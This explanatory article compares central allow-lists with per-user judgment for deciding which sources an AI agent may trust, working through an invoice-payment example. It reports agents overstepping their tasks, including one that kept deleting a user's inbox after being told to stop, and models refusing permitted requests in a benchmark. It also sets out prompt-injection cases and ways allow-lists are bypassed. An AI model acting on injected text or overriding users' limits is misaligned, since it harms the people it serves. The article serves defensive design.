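# Who decides which sources an AI agent may trust: central and decentralized control compared

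## What it means for an AI agent to trust a source

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by reading sources and taking actions through tools. A source is anything outside the agent that gives it content, instructions or code, or that receives data from it, such as a web page, mailbox, file, online service or downloaded program. An agent that misreads a web page may send money or delete files, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Someone therefore has to decide which sources an agent may use, and for what.

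There are four main ways to decide which sources an AI agent may trust. A central authority, meaning a person or body whose decision about a source binds many users, can keep an allow-list of approved sources and block everything else. Each user can judge sources for herself. A reputation system can combine many parties' ratings or past dealings into a score for each source. Finally, the agent can use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and permit specified actions on it. The agent can't reach any resource for which it has no token.

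A small office job is enough to compare central and decentralized control. A clerk asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The agent uses her mailbox, a supplier's website, a service that publishes currency rates, and an invoice-reading tool from a public registry, where developers publish tools for others to find. One message in the mailbox gives a false bank account.

### How an agent works through the job

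*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. In each round the agent takes in an observation, updates its memory, forms a plan, acts through a tool and reads the result, which feeds the next round. One round of the clerk's job might search the mailbox for invoices, the next might pass an attachment to the invoice reader, and a much later one would order the payment. The agent draws each action from a probability distribution that depends on its current plan and its memory, which combines the previous memory with the newest observation. So a message the agent read in the first round can still be in memory when it pays in the twentieth, and can influence which account it pays.

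Tools often reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent data or tools through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, divides the work among three components. The host is the application the clerk has open; it keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy. The host starts a separate client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. The server may run on the clerk's machine or on a stranger's computer on the internet. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits in July 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in the AI company's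 own directory.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should treat every tool as arbitrary code execution and distrust descriptions of what a tool does unless they come from a trusted server. The specification does not define which servers count as trusted, and the protocol cannot enforce either rule. *Jumping the line* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out that a malicious server can put text into the model's context, and so change its behavior, before the agent has used any of the server's tools.

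### Why text can act as a command

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, makes this possible. Someone places text in a source so that an agent treats it as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to think of the problem as similar to SQL injection, as many security engineers did. In SQL injection, an old attack, a person types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. A programmer can prevent this by separating the user's entry from the command, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. The clerk's request, the invoices and the supplier's web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and it predicts the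 next token from the whole sequence. David C calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with less authority can get to act on their behalf.

Developers label the text that current models receive to separate a user's words from other text, such as the contents of a web page, and train the models to rank the user's words higher. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text follows these labels. They trained a classifier to identify labels from the model's internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that it could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied it to text whose style and label disagreed, style had more influence than the label, and tool output that sounded like a user registered mostly as a user's words. Across 1,000 attempts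 to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about the text's source to 70% where it found the most.

Two surveys, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), largely agree that the usual defenses lower the risk but don't create a firm boundary. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build that boundary into the model's architecture by rotating the internal representation of every token that arrives as data. Its experiments fine-tuned plain pretrained models, which are very different from a deployed agent.

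How often injection works depends heavily on the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The entrants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to bring about, so these rates are an upper bound for such single-turn attacks and don't measure how often they happen in real use. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, several of them old or small, on long command-line tasks and found attack success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%.

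Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks through the chat but still failed more often against attacks through tools and external content. Anyone who can send content to an agent can also attack it repeatedly, which makes success more likely. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses.

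A model that never obeyed strangers could still pay the wrong account if it believed a false message saying that a supplier had changed banks. The message would not need to contain a hidden command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that, for filters that screen incoming text, detecting a well-made attack becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it.

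### Four permissions under one word

To trust a source can mean to believe its statements, to follow its instructions, to run its code, or to send it data. The clerk's agent needs all four permissions somewhere, but no source needs all of them in full. A sensible division might look like this:

| Source | Believe its statements | Follow its instructions | Run its code | Send it data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
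| Mailbox | Amounts and due dates that match an order; not a new bank account | No, apart from details such as a payment reference | No | Replies to known suppliers |
| Supplier's website | Contact details and payment terms | As for the mailbox | No | An invoice number, to look up its status |
| Currency-rate service | The day's rate | No | No | Two currencies and a date |
| Invoice-reading tool | The figures it extracts, with checks | Only on how to call it | Yes, if it runs on the clerk's machine | The invoices, and no other mail |

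The mailbox is difficult to approve as a source because the agent needs it to do the job, but approving it lets in text from everyone who has the address. David C cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Strangers may not order payments from the clerk's firm, so an agent that has just read their mail may not either. The rule is sound, but it forces the firm to separate reading mail from making payments.

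The agent should follow some instructions from outside parties, such as "Quote the invoice number with your payment," so a flat ban on them would not work. Such instructions should be able to fill in details of the task the clerk set, but not to change its goal or its payee.

The risk to the clerk depends on where the invoice reader runs. If it runs on her machine, she is running a stranger's code next to her files. If it runs as a remote service, she avoids that risk but gives the stranger her invoices. Anthropic observes that the traditional checks on software, reviewing source code and verifying signatures, address the danger from code but not the danger from injected text.

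The risk of trusting a source also depends on what else the agent is permitted to do. According to OpenAI, an attack needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Reading email from strangers is fairly harmless if the agent can only write summaries. If it can also send files, a list that approves each source on its own merits may still allow a leak.

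### Who sets the rule, who can lift it and where it takes effect

The words "central" and "decentralized" cover three separate questions about control: who sets the policy, who can override it, and where it is enforced. The answers can differ within a single product. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, a company's administrators can centrally set which folders the agent may open, while software on each employee's computer enforces the limit. Products also differ in whether the policy can be overridden. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic warns that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine and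 had no component that could grant an exception.

With an allow-list, the central authority sets the policy and usually keeps the power to override it. The host on the clerk's machine or a gateway on the company's network can check sources against the list. When each user decides, the clerk sets the policy and can override it with a click, and her host enforces it.

Reputation systems are harder to classify as central or decentralized. Many people supply the ratings, but somebody has to choose the formula that combines them and the score below which the agent may not use a source. If a registry chooses both for everyone, only the ratings are decentralized. If the clerk picks her own threshold, the system is closer to individual judgment with better information.

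Using capabilities does not settle who is in charge. The company might issue the agent a token for paying known suppliers up to a fixed sum, or the clerk might issue one that covers this month's invoices and then expires. In both cases, whatever guards the resource enforces the limit, so the payment service checks the token and refuses any payment it doesn't cover. Only someone with the authority to issue a broader token can override the limit. The designs can also be combined. Anthropic, for example, lets administrators authorize an MCP server once for a whole organization, and that central approval then gives each employee individual access through their existing work account.

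### What can go wrong, and how to measure it

Central and decentralized designs differ in how they handle four kinds of failure. First, a source may be malicious from the start, like an invoice reader published to copy users' invoices. Second, an attacker may take over a good source. The false bank account could be an example of either, since the message may have come from a stranger using a lookalike address or from a thief who broke into the supplier's real mail account. A control that catches the stranger can miss the thief. Third, an attacker may compromise the central authority and approve whatever he likes for everyone it serves. Fourth, the user may be mistaken.

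A user's mistake can defeat a well-trained model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee did. The prompt's routine setup steps concealed an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defenses rely on the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user. Only limits on what the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

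Anthropic breaks the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. To compare ways of approving sources, we can split these further into the chance of a wrong approval, the number of users exposed, the damage per exposure, and the time it takes to detect the error and revoke the approval. Suppose someone approves a tampered invoice reader by mistake, and the agents of 200 clerks at different firms use it. If each firm loses $5,000 a day and nobody revokes the approval for ten days, the total loss is $10 million. Revoking it after one day or limiting the tool to 20 clerks would each reduce the loss to $1 million. The arithmetic is crude, because a stolen password can do all its damage in the first hour, but it shows why the speed of revocation matters as well as the quality of the original decision.

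Detection can be slow even when people are diligent, because a successful attack can be hard to see. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it met several conditions, including leaving no sign in the agent's final answer, and 8,648 attempts qualified. The logs may not help either, because when injected text steers an agent into sending data out, they show an ordinary, authorized request. The damage from each exposure is easier to control. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service employee whom some callers will certainly deceive, so the employer caps the refunds that the system will pay. A cap on payments to new accounts would limit the damage in the clerk's case.

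The remaining measure is the number of useful sources wrongly refused. Without it, a design that blocked every source would score best, even though the agent could not pay the invoices. Reducing wrong refusals tends to increase wrong approvals, and vice versa, as in the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code on the user's behalf. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. These figures are for commands, not sources, but whoever approves sources must also choose which error to make more often.

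## The case for a central allow-list

Administrators who use an allow-list accept in advance that wrongly blocking a tool will be a more common error than wrongly approving one. Employees will sometimes go without a harmless tool, but the administrators expect few bad approvals because someone who knows how to inspect a tool has done so before any employee's agent connects to it.

### The administrators' argument

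To judge the invoice reader, someone has to read its code, find out who maintains it and check where it sends data. The US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organizations that audit code to give MCP servers their strictest review, to run the servers themselves where possible and to offer them to staff through an internal registry. It notes that many popular servers no longer have anyone maintaining them. A clerk in accounts payable has neither the training nor the time to check whether a server is still maintained.

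The clerk has only a name and a description to go on, and both can mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six national cyber agencies, warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. It adds that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the clerk can't safely leave the choice to the agent either. The paper recommends an allow-list of specific versions of each tool, with regular checks that those versions are still secure.

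Her approval can also go out of date. According to the NSA, a server that a user has approved can often gain new abilities or access to more data without a fresh approval, and the user may never hear of the change. Watching for such changes is not part of the clerk's job, but it can be part of an administrator's.

A central list also applies the same rules to everyone in a company. If 200 clerks each pick their own invoice reader, the company may end up sending its invoices to a dozen unfamiliar providers, and its security staff cannot inspect a dozen tools as well as they could inspect one. The list also gives the company a record to check after a theft. The MCP specification lets developers decide what to log, and the NSA reports that many log little or nothing, but with a central list the company can at least establish who approved the tool and when.

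The best argument for a central allow-list is that its administrators can revoke a tool for everyone at once. If all 200 clerks in the earlier example used one list, and the administrators withdrew the tampered tool an hour after discovering the problem, the company would lose about $42,000 in that hour, at $5,000 a day for each clerk. If each clerk had to read a warning and remove the tool, some would probably still be using it a week later. However, a mistaken approval would reach all 200 clerks as quickly as a revocation.

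### How GitHub's list works

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, has offered a central allow-list for Copilot, its AI programming agent, since August 2026. The same mechanism could govern an agent that pays invoices.

The administrators keep their policy in a settings file, managed-settings.json. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* explains that the file can hold one list of MCP servers that may run and another of servers that may not. An administrator saves the file in a private repository, and each employee's copy of Copilot fetches it from there. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, a change takes effect within about an hour, or immediately after the employee restarts Copilot or signs in again. Because the file is in a repository, colleagues can review each change and look up old ones. A company can also copy the file directly to its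 machines, but then any machine it misses has no restrictions.

Each entry on the list identifies a server in one of three ways, which GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* defines:

- A URL entry covers a remote server. It can contain an asterisk as a wildcard, so one entry can approve every address under a host.
- A command entry covers a server that runs on the employee's machine. The command and all its arguments must match exactly and in order, with no wildcards.
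- A name entry matches the label that the employee's own settings give to the server.

One URL can be written in many ways, so Copilot converts both the entry and the server's address to a standard form before comparing them. It puts the host in lower case, rewrites international characters in a plain-letter encoding, and removes the default port number. It also decodes percent codes in the host name, so that "%65vil" becomes "evil". Without this decoding, a person could get around a ban on a host by writing its name with percent codes that still lead to the same machine.

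Wildcards can also let an unapproved server through. Suppose the company approves `*.example.com/*`, and a stranger runs a server at `stranger.test/x.example.com/pay`. A simple text comparison would let the first asterisk stand for "stranger.test/x" and accept the address. Copilot rejects it because it does not let a wildcard in the host name extend past the slash where the path begins.

Several policies can apply to the same employee, for instance one from GitHub and another from the company's device-management software. A server must then be on every allow-list, and a match on any block-list is enough to stop it. If the allow-lists are A₁ to Aₙ and the block-lists are D₁ to Dₘ, the servers that may run are:

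(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) \ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₘ)

Adding a layer can therefore only remove servers. A company that wants more flexibility can mark its list as overridable, which lets particular teams have their own lists. The accounts department could then have an invoice reader that the engineers do not need.

Copilot blocks access when the policy is malformed or cannot be verified. Administrators can also require a fresh download of the policy at every start. Copilot's command-line version then will not use an older saved copy, and in Microsoft's VS Code editor, Copilot's features stop working until the download succeeds. This prevents users from keeping an old policy by staying offline, but a network fault on the last day of the month could also stop the payments.

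The list has exceptions. No block-list entry can stop GitHub's own built-in server. In cloud sessions, the lists do not apply to servers that a code repository defines in its own agent profiles, so administrators have to block those with a firewall. VS Code can also run Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, two agents that cannot enforce Copilot's rules. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that the editor disables both by default wherever a company uses managed settings. The company can permit them, but their sessions then run without the allow-list.

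### Why matching by name fails

An employee can install any server and label it "invoice-reader", so GitHub calls the name entry a convenience and "not a security control". In VS Code, once a list contains any URL entries, a remote server must match one of them, even if its name is approved. Command entries restrict local servers in the same way.

GitHub's other way of restricting servers has the same weakness throughout. A company can host its own registry of approved servers and set Copilot to accept nothing else. But according to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, Copilot checks only the server's name or ID, and users can get around the check by editing their configuration files. An employee could keep the approved ID and change the address or command next to it. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends the settings file instead and says the registry method is not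 a priority for development. Recent versions of VS Code follow the allow-list where the two disagree, so a server in the registry can't run if it is missing from the list.

Google made names safe to use in Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. Under Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls*, the program matches servers by name, then replaces the address in the employee's settings with the administrator's and deletes any local command. An employee who gives a rogue server an approved name is therefore connected to the approved server.

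### Similar lists with different defaults

Anthropic's controls for Claude Code use the same three kinds of entry as GitHub's and the same names for the two lists, but they combine allow-lists in the opposite way. By default, Anthropic merges the administrator's list with the employee's own, so an employee can add a server that the administrator left out. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's allow-lists. An administrator who copied a working list from Copilot and overlooked that setting would still leave employees free to add other servers.

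Claude Code also has a stricter option that Anthropic calls exclusive control. The administrator installs a file that defines a fixed set of servers, and employees cannot add others, though they can still block one for themselves. This suits a clerk who needs the same few tools every month, but it would be a nuisance for a programmer who tries new tools every week.

When Claude Code compares a server with a command entry on the allow-list, it ignores environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. Some of these variables change what code a program loads, so a server can match the approved command and still run something the administrator never saw. Anthropic's remedy is for administrators to define the server themselves, including its variables. Amp, another programming agent, blocks servers that set such variables, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist*.

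Even an empty allow-list means different things in different products. In Copilot it blocks every server except the built-in ones, whereas in Gemini CLI it leaves the employee's own settings in force. A company that moved its empty list from Copilot to Gemini CLI could therefore remove the restriction entirely.

Blocking can also confuse the people it affects. In Claude Code, a blocked server may disappear without any message, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell employees beforehand. A clerk whose invoice reader disappeared would probably assume it was broken, and might look for another way to do the job.

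The administrators' argument depends on expertise that none of these products supplies. The software only enforces a decision that somebody at the company has to make. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server. A bank can employ people to read a tool's code, but a firm of 15 people with one part-time IT contractor will most likely approve whatever is popular. Its central list will then reflect no more expertise than the clerk's own choices would.

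### Evidence from application allow-listing

Allow-lists for MCP servers are too new to have much of a record, but companies have used similar lists for ordinary software for well over a decade. Application allow-listing, also called application control, lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list. It is one of the Essential Eight, the Australian government's set of basic security measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011, last revised in 2023) describes it as "one of the most effective mitigation strategies".

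The guidance is the judgment of a national cyber security agency, so it deserves some weight, but it includes no measurement of how many break-ins an allow-list would prevent. The agency still supports the wider framework. In October 2026 it launched the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* as an evolution of the Essential Eight, and it is keeping both during the transition.

The Australian guidance is more useful on how to identify a program. It rejects file names and package names because anyone can change them, which is also GitHub's objection to server names. It accepts three kinds of rule, each a compromise between precision and labor. A hash rule uses a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It is exact, but every update changes the fingerprint and needs a new approval. A publisher rule relies on the software company's digital signature and the product's name. It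 survives updates, but it also approves new versions that nobody at the customer has examined. A path rule approves everything in a certain folder, so its reliability depends on the controls on who can write to that folder.

Most MCP allow-lists sit at the convenient end of this range. A URL entry approves whatever the operator currently runs at that address. GitHub's own sample file approves the "latest" version of a browser-control package, and Amp approves packages by name, regardless of version. This falls short of the six cyber agencies' advice that lists cover versions as well as tools. A Copilot administrator can get closer by putting a version number in a command entry, since every argument has to match, but then has to approve each update, including urgent security fixes.

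That upkeep is ongoing. The Australian Signals Directorate expects organizations to identify the programs they need, write rules for them, manage every later change and validate the whole arrangement at least once a year. Organizations also need a block-list, because most allow-lists approve Microsoft's own programs by default and attackers have learned to misuse some of them. The agency tells organizations to block the ones that Microsoft has identified as risky, and its *Application control* requires this block-list at the two higher levels of the Essential Eight.

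Google tried to share the work among its staff. Its open-source program Santa allows or blocks software on Macs according to central rules. Employees could vote for the programs they wanted through a companion system, Upvote. A program with enough votes could run on individual employees' machines, and one that reached a higher threshold could run across the company. Administrators set the thresholds and could still ban a program. Voting can spare administrators many routine requests. However, employees who vote for an invoice reader know that it saves them time, but usually don't know what it does with the invoices.

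The best-known failure of application allow-listing involved Bit9, an American firm that sold allow-listing software. In February 2013 Bit9 disclosed that intruders had gained access to one of its code-signing certificates and used it to sign malware. The firm had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers. Its customers' machines trusted software with Bit9's signature, so the malware could run on systems that blocked almost everything else. Bit9 said that three customers were affected, and it revoked the certificate. The intruders' decision to go through Bit9 suggests that its customers' lists were hard to bypass directly, but it also means that those lists were only as secure as Bit9 itself.

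All this experience concerns permission to run code, which is one of the four permissions a source may need. Application control stops an unapproved program from starting. It was not designed to check whether the text in an approved program is true, or whether that program should receive a particular file. The experience therefore supports an allow-list for the invoice reader much more than for the mailbox.

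### The invoice job under an allow-list

Suppose the clerk's company governs her agent with rules like GitHub's. The administrators have approved one invoice reader, a currency server and a server that connects to company mail.

| Source | What the allow-list can decide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice-reading tool | Whether it may run, and from which address or by which command | Which version runs, unless the command fixes it; whether the figures are right |
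| Currency-rate service | Whether the agent may connect to it | Whether the day's rate is right |
| Supplier's website | Nothing, because separate rules cover websites | Whether the agent may visit, and what it should believe there |
| Mailbox | Whether the agent may connect to company mail | Which messages to believe |

The list works well for the currency service, which has a fixed address. It also helps with the invoice reader by keeping out the lookalike that the clerk might have picked from a public registry. It does not limit the damage if someone later tampers with the approved tool. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems and email, where an attacker who took over one minor tool could approve payments without setting off an alarm.

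A different part of GitHub's settings file covers websites, and administrators can use it to block a domain, allow it, or require a person's approval. Once a company has any such rules, Copilot asks for approval before it visits a domain the rules don't cover. So an administrator has to add every new supplier's website, or the clerk has to decide whether to approve it. An administrator can keep up with a few dozen suppliers who rarely change, but if the company takes on new ones every week, the clerk will end up making many of the decisions despite the central list.

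Once the administrators have approved the mail server, the list cannot separate the message with the false bank account from the others, whether its entries are for URLs, commands or names. The administrators could require the agent to get a person's approval each time it contacts the payment service's website. Copilot does not accept an earlier approval for such a rule, and employees cannot switch the rule off by choosing the mode that skips approvals. The clerk would then have a chance to stop the payment, but she would have to notice that the account number was new.

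## The case for letting each user decide

GitHub's controls determine which tools the clerk's agent may run, but she still has to notice that an account number is new. People who favor individual control would say she is the right person to notice. Whether a source is safe often depends on the task, and whoever set the task usually knows more about it than an administrator does.

### What the user knows

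The clerk may know that a supplier has used the same bank for six years, and she may have had the supplier's phone number since long before the suspicious message arrived. An administrator could not put such facts into a list of approved servers.

The clerk can also use sources that no administrator has heard of. If the company hires a printing firm abroad, she can let her agent read the firm's website that morning instead of waiting for someone to approve it. Freelancers and households have no administrator to approve sources for them.

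A freelancer who pays her own bills also has a reason to be careful, because she could lose her own money. The clerk has less reason, because her employer would bear most of the loss from a false bank account, while every extra check would delay her.

Finally, when users decide for themselves, one person's mistake need not affect anyone else. Suppose an administrator choosing for 200 clerks has a 2% chance of approving a tampered invoice reader, and each clerk choosing separately has the same chance. On average, four clerks end up with the bad tool either way. But the administrator's mistake would expose all 200, whereas separate choices would almost never expose more than ten. Individual choice therefore prevents the worst case without reducing the average loss, and an administrator who judges tools even slightly better than the clerks would do better on average. The calculation assumes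 that the clerks err independently, which is doubtful if they all rely on the same AI model.

People also differ in how closely they want to supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much independence they gave them in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. A company that set one level of supervision for each kind of work would suit many of its developers badly. But the developers who give their agents the most freedom may be wrong to do so.

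### How products ask for permission

In the simplest design, the user is asked to approve each action. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network.

When a user opens a project, Claude Code displays the question "Do you trust this folder?" because a project can contain settings that make the program run commands. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review a change, and Claude Code read the project's settings and ran a command from them before it displayed the question. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such settings until the user accepts.

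Other products ask the user only before a sensitive step. ChatGPT checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. OpenAI says ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

Software outside the model must enforce the answers to all these questions. Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting," but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

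The user also needs to understand what she is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, 31 involved a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear, and some involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

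### What browser warnings showed

Security researchers argued about users' judgment long before users had AI agents to supervise. When a web browser cannot verify a site's identity, it shows an SSL warning, named after the protocol that secures the connection. The user can then leave or continue to the site.

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed such warnings to 100 people looking up information in a laboratory. On a bank's website, 90% of Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 users clicked through, as did 55% of Firefox 3 users, who saw a new warning. The rates were higher on a library's website.

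Four years later, Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. They found much lower click-through rates for most types:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Sunshine and colleagues tested only SSL warnings, so the fairest comparison is between the 55% clickthrough rate they found for Firefox 3 and the 33% rate for Firefox in 2013. The wording of the warning had changed in between. The laboratory setting probably also raised the earlier figure. In a later study with a similar design, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

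The kind of warning matters too. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas a badly configured server could set off an SSL warning on a harmless site. Chrome's click-through rate for SSL warnings may also have been high because Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site. Someone who left one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

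Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through the most common SSL error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate. They also clicked through the common error faster. They opened the explanation on only 1.6% of SSL warnings. Users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical, ignored several kinds of warning more often than other users.

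People can make good decisions when warnings are rare and nearly always right. But when an agent asks before every command, most of its questions are about harmless actions.

### Approval fatigue

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August, put the figure at 97%. A perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates do not prove carelessness.

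A better test is whether people stop dangerous requests. According to Hyrax, a software site that reported on Anthropic's August results, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's classifier, which can approve commands on the user's behalf, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

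The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported similar habits. About 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They did this most often for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%), the actions that expose an agent to new sources. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

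Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. Blockchain News reports that in an Anthropic study, full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by the 750th session, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That suits a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but the clerk may be unable to recall a payment.

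Anthropic itself doubts that individual approval suits office workers. It designed Cowork around a fixed boundary because it did not expect these workers to judge technical commands. It says administrators should set an always-on limit where judging an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks.

Plainer language might make that expertise unnecessary. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. Every prompt described the action in plain words, including any amount or recipient.

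One group approved or denied every action and blocked 60% of the seven. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven, and blocked 54% of the seven. People in the third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked about 40% of the seven. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

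Nobody in the study could lose real money, and some participants may have wanted the insurance, which counted as overreach because the task did not include it. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that users will set firm limits in advance, since most of these users put off the decision and then said yes.

### Letting the agent judge

Alternatively, each user's own agent could judge the sources. This is still decentralized, since no authority decides for everyone. The agent can read every source in full, and the newest models are also good at ignoring planted commands, as Claude Opus 5 did in the browser tests.

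Attackers have responded by making their text more plausible. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that was a friendly email about a company restructuring. Among ordinary-looking tasks, the email told the reader's assistant that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. Newer models would probably do better, but an agent that recognizes a suspicious tone still has to work out who is entitled to ask for what.

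*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in ten models. It uses 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is legitimate in one version and forbidden in the other. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include emailing a client's contact list. The agent should comply if a verified colleague wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always complies or always refuses scores zero.

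Without any information about the author or the user's permissions, the two versions in each pair looked identical to the models, which passed 5.8% of pairs by luck. When the software labeled each document with its author and listed what the user was allowed to do, the models passed 49%. A perfect outside check that blocked every forbidden action would raise this only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out more than a third of the legitimate requests. Some refused because the data seemed sensitive, even though the user had permission. The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2026 on models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger models have come out since.

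Better models will still need labels. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source agent systems and found that none gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of the user's permissions. Someone has to verify identities before an agent can judge them, so the agent's judgment depends partly on someone else's decision. A label could show the clerk that a message came from a lookalike address, but not that the supplier's account had been hijacked.

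Attackers can also target how an agent chooses tools. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs named PromptMink and attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers published packages (bundles of reusable code) on npm, a public registry for JavaScript. Some packages served as bait. They did useful cryptocurrency work, came with documentation promoting how well they did it, and contained no malicious code themselves, but they loaded a second package that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of these second packages in October 2025, the attackers published an identical one under a new name the same day, and the bait packages kept their good reputation.

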